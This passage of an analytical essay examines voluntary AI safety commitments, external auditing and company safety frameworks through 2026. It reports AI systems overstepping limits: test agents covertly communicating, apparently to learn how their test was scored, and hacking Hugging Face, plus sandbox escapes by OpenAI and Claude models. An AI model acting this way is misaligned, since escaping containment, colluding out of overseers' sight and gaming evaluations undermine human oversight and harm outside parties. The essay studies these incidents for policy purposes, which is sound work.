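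OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. A whaling captain who cheated could lose help he needed from other captains, but a careless AI developer would lose little if OpenAI loosened its safeguards in response, and the public would bear the extra risk.

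### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first joint promises on 21 July 2023, when they agreed to eight commitments at the White House. These included having outside experts test their models before release, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, and developing ways to mark AI-generated material. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth in July 2024. The first seven said their promises would last until regulation covering much the same issues came into force, but they appointed nobody to check that they kept them.

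Companies made the second round of promises in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including one from China, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

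That last promise is the strongest in any of the joint statements, but each company sets its own thresholds and so decides when the promise applies.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for machines cleverer than people.

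Apart from the signatures, the text fills one page. It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its makers intend, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
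3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord says only that companies "should" establish the four layers, as Mascellino reported, though some news reports made it sound like a regulation. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the accord at length, says it "mandates" them. The accord sets no penalty for a company that does not establish the layers, assigns no government body to review compliance, and does not require anyone to publish audit results.

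The third layer is also narrower than it looks, because the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, and the monitor does so. An auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even if nobody outside the company thinks half is enough. The chemical industry's audits of management systems had the same limitation.

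None of the four layers specifies a capability level at which a company must hold a model back. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all signed at Seoul, so the idea of such a limit was not new to them. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft and Amazon joined both earlier rounds but did not sign this one.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices. The accord therefore mostly recorded what the companies were doing, much as McDowell thinks the first mining codes recorded customs that miners already kept. Such a record can still matter, since California's courts could later enforce the mining codes partly because they were written down. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. However, the mining codes gave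 the size of a claim in feet, and the accord contains no comparable figure for a judge to apply.

The companies and the administration disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta agreed with Amodei on this. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that the models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily, which, if true, will also make the external auditors' work difficult.

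The president does have some informal power over the signatories, because they sell to the federal government and need its goodwill on chip exports and electricity supplies. A company that ignored a promise it had made beside him might lose some of that business or goodwill. But he could also use this power, or forgive a breach, for reasons unrelated to safety, so it is a poor substitute for a penalty that everyone knows in advance.

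### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration set up an AI task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and began 120 days of work that should end in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force would commission a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

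On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

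The fifth commitment is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. On 1 January anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia for the name of its auditor. Having to answer may embarrass a company. The signatories can also compare themselves with one another for the first time.

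However, the deadlines are in an odd order. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so most will have little to review. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the controls. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover.

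Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. This saves the officials from holding six separate conversations, and it puts an association of the companies between each company and the government. The nuclear operators' association, INPO, is in a similar position, but it inspects its members' plants itself.

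### Who chooses the auditor?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

There is a good case for that view. A one-page commitment leaves the companies free to improve their controls as they learn. INPO also began with promises by executives and only later gained the means to enforce them. On this argument, critics are holding the accord to a standard that INPO would not have met at the same age.

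The most obvious objection to the accord is that each company chooses its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason not to upset the client, and a company that dislikes one auditor's methods can hire another. Listed firms also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and most people still find those audits useful. But those audits have safeguards that the accord doesn't provide for. The law requires listed firms to publish the accountants' opinion, a public board inspects the accountants' work, and investors can sue the accountants.

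An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the arrangement can matter. The state required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Between 2009 and 2011 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared factories that hired their own auditors as usual with a second group, chosen at random. For that group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

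Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the second group were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. AI auditors may also care more about their reputations than factory auditors do, since there are few of them and their clients are famous. But factory smoke has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument. If auditors could misreport a number that someone else could check the next day, they should find it easier to be too generous when judging whether an AI company's monitoring is adequate.

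Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, makes a broader objection. He argues that developers are racing one another while the American people bear the consequences, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risks. Even an honest auditor would not resolve this objection, because the accord lets the company read the auditor's report and release the model anyway. Only the board committee could stop the release, and its members are directors of the same company.

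### The planned Standards Authority

Some of the companies want to go further and create a standards body for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. The companies first wanted it to have federal oversight, but that version stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises a report in The Information that the companies had tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives. In December the task force chose the older Frontier Model Forum as its channel to the industry,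 which suggests that the new body was not yet ready for that role.

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Certification could partly meet the objection about auditors. If the Authority also assigned an auditor to each company and paid the fee from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, no company could shop around for a lenient one. But the companies would still run the body that certified their auditors, unless they gave up control of its board.

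The three companies modelled the Authority on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. But brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because the law makes membership compulsory. The Authority's founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Unless the Authority had legal backing, a company it expelled could keep selling its models. The remaining members could refuse to do business with that company, but they would risk an antitrust suit, because AI companies lack the exemption that Congress gave securities dealers.

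Even a weak Authority might be useful. Common definitions of a reportable incident would make it easier to compare companies, and customers or insurers might start asking for certified audits. A strong Authority would raise a different worry, because three of the largest developers would be writing tests for smaller rivals and for companies that release open-weight models. Those tests would be legitimate conduct rules if any careful company could pass them, but if only companies with their own data centres could afford them, they would work more like the cattlemen's rules on who could join a roundup.

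### What could happen to a company that broke its word?

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Who signed it | Who checks | Penalty in the text | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Each developer | The developer alone | Mostly its own staff | None | The developer |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies and the Biden administration | 7 companies, later 16 | Nobody named | None | No procedure |
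| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The companies with the British and South Korean governments | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company, with outsiders as it sees fit | None | No procedure, but each company sets its own thresholds |
| White House accord, 2026 | The companies and the Trump administration | 6 companies | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | None | No procedure |
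| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not settled | Reportedly, auditors it certifies | Not settled | Not settled |

New statements keep appearing, including the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. A principle can be enforced only once someone turns it into a rule specific enough for an outsider to notice when it is broken.

Governments can make a company's promise legally enforceable after the company has made it. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state's attorney general can enforce part of a private document. American law also punishes companies that mislead customers or investors. A court is unlikely to order a company to keep a promise it made to the public at large, but the company may be liable if it said it was running a test and was not.

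This gives companies an awkward incentive to be vague, because exact promises give prosecutors and shareholders something to hold them to. Lawyers who review a safety framework before publication will therefore prefer "will aim to" over "will", and the wording about the board committees' January meeting is already the weaker kind.

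## Have the companies kept their promises?

It is hard to tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to catch insiders who might steal its model weights, and whether it rewarded outsiders who found flaws. A company earned a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

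The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments described.

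Some promises fared much better than others. This is how many of the 16 companies earned a point for each of these:

| Promise | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share such information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for every kind of risk on the White House list | 2 |
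| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which is also how it sells them. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of them scored nothing. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right. The other five companies earned at most two of the three points each, which would make 21 per cent at most.)

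A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have good reason not to disclose their security measures, because the details could help attackers. Some of the signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to protect.

Other scores were generous. Meta received its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because half of them made no models that produce either.

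It is harder to tell whether signing changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms because the law required every large factory to report its emissions. Nobody collects such figures for AI safety. Wang and colleagues counted documents, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would have scored lower if it had never signed.

One of their findings differs from the chemical industry's record, where firms that polluted more were more likely to belong to the programme. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' trade association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. But those six include the largest developers, which also have the most staff to write such documents.

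### How Anthropic dropped its pause

The scoring treated the promises as fixed, but a company can rewrite its own safety framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

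The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment with two lists, which also appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. One list contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

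Anthropic's plans are close to its recommendations for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, the threshold it had to apply to Claude Opus 4. It expects to meet its own recommendation there. The gap is wider for models that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons of this kind. For those models, Anthropic recommends defences that would usually hold against attackers with plenty of money and staff, while it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and send policy recommendations to officials.

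Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost reports that the company also gave Business Insider two practical reasons, "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

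The argument is serious. The geneticists of 1974 could wait partly because their rivals were waiting too, and Anthropic had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. But it also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

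Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Strictly speaking, Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy.

Smaller commitments remain in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also aims to follow its own industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.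 The company itself judges whether these conditions are met, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, has made some of its safeguards depend on its rivals'. Its February 2025 framework treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. From October 2024, even Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under such clauses, a company with weak safeguards can give its rivals grounds to loosen theirs.

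### A gap nobody noticed, and a goal met early

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also had to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of its current models, the safeguards in place, and any cases where the company departed from what it had described before. The second report, published in August, is 186 pages long.

That report disclosed a failure in one of the safeguards that defenders of voluntary codes would cite first. Anthropic had adopted classifiers to block help with weapons when it released Claude Opus 4. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in those classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. In the model of repeated dealing, cheating benefits the cheater more the longer others take to notice it. An accidental gap is not cheating, but if Anthropic took eleven months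 to find a gap in its own system, a rival or a customer would probably have taken longer.

However, the public knows about the gap because Anthropic reported it. Mowshowitz doubted that the reports would be useful but changed his mind. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, he notes that the company revealed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming. He adds the condition that it must not be leaving out the worst.

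Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which it calls ambitious but not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with rewards programmes it had run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a test, but Anthropic both designed the test and judged the result.

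### One threshold in practice

The most revealing case so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this, with two ways to reach it. One is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" its models to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and for that trend to look likely to lead to still faster progress.

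"Double" here means two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate means getting two such increases in a year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic has kept up over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

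Researchers would have to speed up by far more than double to produce this, according to a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. It must then keep rising as the easy ideas run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times by now. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times in informal polls, but those are very loose evidence.

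Anthropic concluded in its first risk report, in February 2026, that the danger from automated research was low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

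In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

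METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

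Anthropic's public statement, "less than a factor of two", was true, because the figure was 1.97. But METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that seems right. A member of Congress who read Anthropic's wording in August would probably not have guessed that the company was within 2 per cent of its own threshold.

Anthropic's position changed quickly once it began preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before,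 it had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The plainest statement that the company had crossed its own line was therefore in a document in which it is illegal to mislead investors. That may be a coincidence of timing, since METR had published its findings five days earlier, but it fits the general point that companies choose their words more carefully when they can be sued over them.

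Anthropic deserves some credit for including "expect" in the definition. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waited for them would always act late. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast is the cautious choice, but it leaves outsiders with little to check, because Anthropic has not revealed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

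Even an outsider with all the data would struggle to say when the company crossed the line, whereas a Californian miner could check a 100-foot mining claim with a rope. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In METR's main analysis, a combined score from many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

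### What crossing the line required

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans unconventional security research and systematic tests of whether its models have goals it did not intend. It will publish reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer.

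Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at the same threshold are much stricter. It recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them either. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself before going further.

The 2023 policy would have required a company to stop if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". Its remaining pledge to pause depends on what competitors are doing, and Anthropic alone judges that.

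Whether Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report also depends on its own judgment. Review becomes compulsory when the report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its overall progress meets the threshold but that its newest released model probably does not. It could therefore argue that the duty has not yet begun, although it has been inviting outside reviews.

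### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

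OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued the company in November. Two months after the break-in, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which includes a clause against hacking by models.

The incident is hard to classify as a promise kept or broken. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test its models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, before release, and this was such a test. The safety frameworks concentrate on what a company must do before it releases a model, but here the harm to an outsider came from inside the laboratory, before any question of release. The four escapes by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed also began inside the laboratory.

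Unlike the farmers on the Yuba, who could not find out whose gravel had buried their land, Hugging Face could at least learn what had happened, because it was a company with its own records and OpenAI let an outsider investigate.

### Letting outsiders in

The companies' best answer to the charge that they assess themselves is that they have begun to let outsiders examine their work. METR's study of Anthropic's research is the most thorough example. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal figures on training, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies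 give it free use of their models.

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence, but it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

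Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a good account of how one laboratory doubled its speed would be very useful to others. But it would justify hiding almost any evidence about this threshold, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

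Nuclear operators also keep their inspection reports confidential, but their insurer reads them and the regulator can close a plant. No outsider with comparable power over Anthropic is known to have read METR's unredacted assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the company for allowing the study and accepts the redactions as necessary to get it, but suggests that Congress demand the complete text.

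By contrast, the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their makers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but let METR publish all of it after minor changes of wording and clarification. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism when no trade secrets are involved.

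Both companies have since made longer arrangements. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ:

| Arrangement | What the outsiders could see | What the company could hold back |
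|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review, but it held back nothing |
| METR's study of research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data, and interviews | Any non-public information, including most of the best evidence |
| METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Much of what employees see | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
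| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 2026 | Whatever each agreement covers | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |

The loss of the veto is a real change. When a company can suppress bad reviews, the good ones are less convincing, because readers never learn how many it suppressed. OpenAI's right to request a delay is less serious, but the field moves so fast that a report on a model's dangers may come out after the company has replaced the model.

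In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when the factories no longer chose and paid them. METR meets half of that condition because it takes no fee. Anthropic's policy also requires the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust that elects some of its directors must approve those reviewers. But a laboratory still chooses its evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Very few organisations can do this work, and METR now does it for both companies. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compared its outside evaluators, come from a regulator whether the bank likes it or not. The regulator can act on what they find, whereas METR can only publish.

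### Who will slow down first?

On 12 September 2026, while METR was collecting its data, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. METR's results later showed that his company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as a plan to go ahead with the resident evaluators but to slow development only as part of an industry-wide agreement. He also notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

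That is consistent with the revised safety policy and the reasons Anthropic gave for revising it. The geneticists of 1974 faced the same problem, but Paul Berg postponed his own experiment before asking everyone else to wait.

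## Does AI meet the conditions under which private codes held?

OpenAI did stop before its rivals, at least for a while. In August 2026 it paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

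Whalers and lobstermen did not have to rely on this kind of goodwill. They formed small groups whose members expected to keep dealing with one another, and they caught and punished breaches quickly. What they stood to gain or lose stayed fairly stable, and they bore most of the harm from a breach themselves.

### A small group with others close behind

The leading AI developers know each other about as well as the whaling captains did. Researchers move between companies, and the same few evaluators work with several of them. The developers also return favours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's training progress on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's figures twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that labs rarely share such data and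 that he was "responding in kind".

But the companies do not all want the same rules. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes the failure of a plan for a joint public-private regulator to open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Meta and Nvidia then signed the White House accord, which has no regulator.

The group is also hard to keep small. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the number of developers was rising rapidly and that the cost of building such systems was falling every year. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about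 six months behind. Neither model's developer signed the accord.

If all six signatories stopped just short of some dangerous ability, a company outside the accord could, at that pace, publish a model with that ability about three months later. It might take longer, because followers learn from what the leaders release. Even so, an agreement among the leaders would mostly just delay such a model.

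A harbour gang can cut an outsider's traps, but the frontier developers have no lawful way to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing models in use. Fifteen already had a working commercial basis, but only where the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very skilled. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, can remove its built-in safeguards.

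### Would common standards shut out smaller developers?

The planned Standards Authority would decide which models need testing. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round, though the Authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, because open-weight developers would have to pass tests they had no part in writing.

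The cost of complying is one reason for that fear. Suppose a code required every company to get an outside audit costing $20 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while a company with $50 million would have to spend 40 per cent, which it could not afford.

OpenAI's leaders have said they do not want this. In 2023 they warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. OpenAI also wrote in *Introducing AI Futures* that no single company "or oligopoly" should control the economy.

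A high, fixed capability threshold would exempt small developers only until falling costs let them build models that exceed it. A threshold that rises with the leading models could continue to exempt a small company even if it built something dangerous. The fixed threshold seems better to me because the danger to outsiders depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against others. A common fund could pay for smaller companies' audits.

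Open-weight developers have a harder problem than cost, because a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would exclude all of them. The rule would pass the test that the frontier codes often failed, since it concerns what a developer does, and Google would also break it if it published its best model's weights. But the rule would be justified only for abilities whose dangers outweigh the benefits of open models, which let outsiders study AI and use it without the leading developers' permission.

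The danger that AI accords will keep others out of the business is still mostly in the future. The Fort Dodge claim club drove settlers off land, but the accords have not excluded anyone so far. They loosely bind the companies that signed them and don't apply to anyone else.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety rationale does not automatically exempt them. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that a profession cannot justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

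In another case, a private fire-protection association was deciding whether its electrical safety code, which many governments adopted as law, should allow plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

These cases leave room for a good deal of cooperation. Companies can usually agree on how to test for a danger or what counts as an incident, especially if smaller rivals and independent experts have a say. A promise not to build a model above a certain ability is legally riskier, because it limits how good a competitor's product may be. The engineers lost when they argued that safety justified limiting competition, although a court might well take the danger from advanced AI more seriously.

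Companies run less legal risk if each sets its own limit independently. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan in roughly those terms, as a measure that labs could "individually" use. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman hopes the field can agree to common limits. Firmer commitments between companies would probably make their code work better, but would also make it look more like the kind of agreement the law forbids.

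Antitrust law also limits how AI companies can punish one another. Ostrom's irrigators could impound a cow for a few days, but AI developers have no comparable penalty. Nvidia could badly hurt most rivals by refusing to sell them chips, but such a boycott would invite a lawsuit and be far too severe for a late safety report. Companies can still criticise each other in public and withhold favours, such as early warning of a security flaw, but these penalties are mild and companies have nothing stronger to follow them with.

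### Can anyone see a breach?

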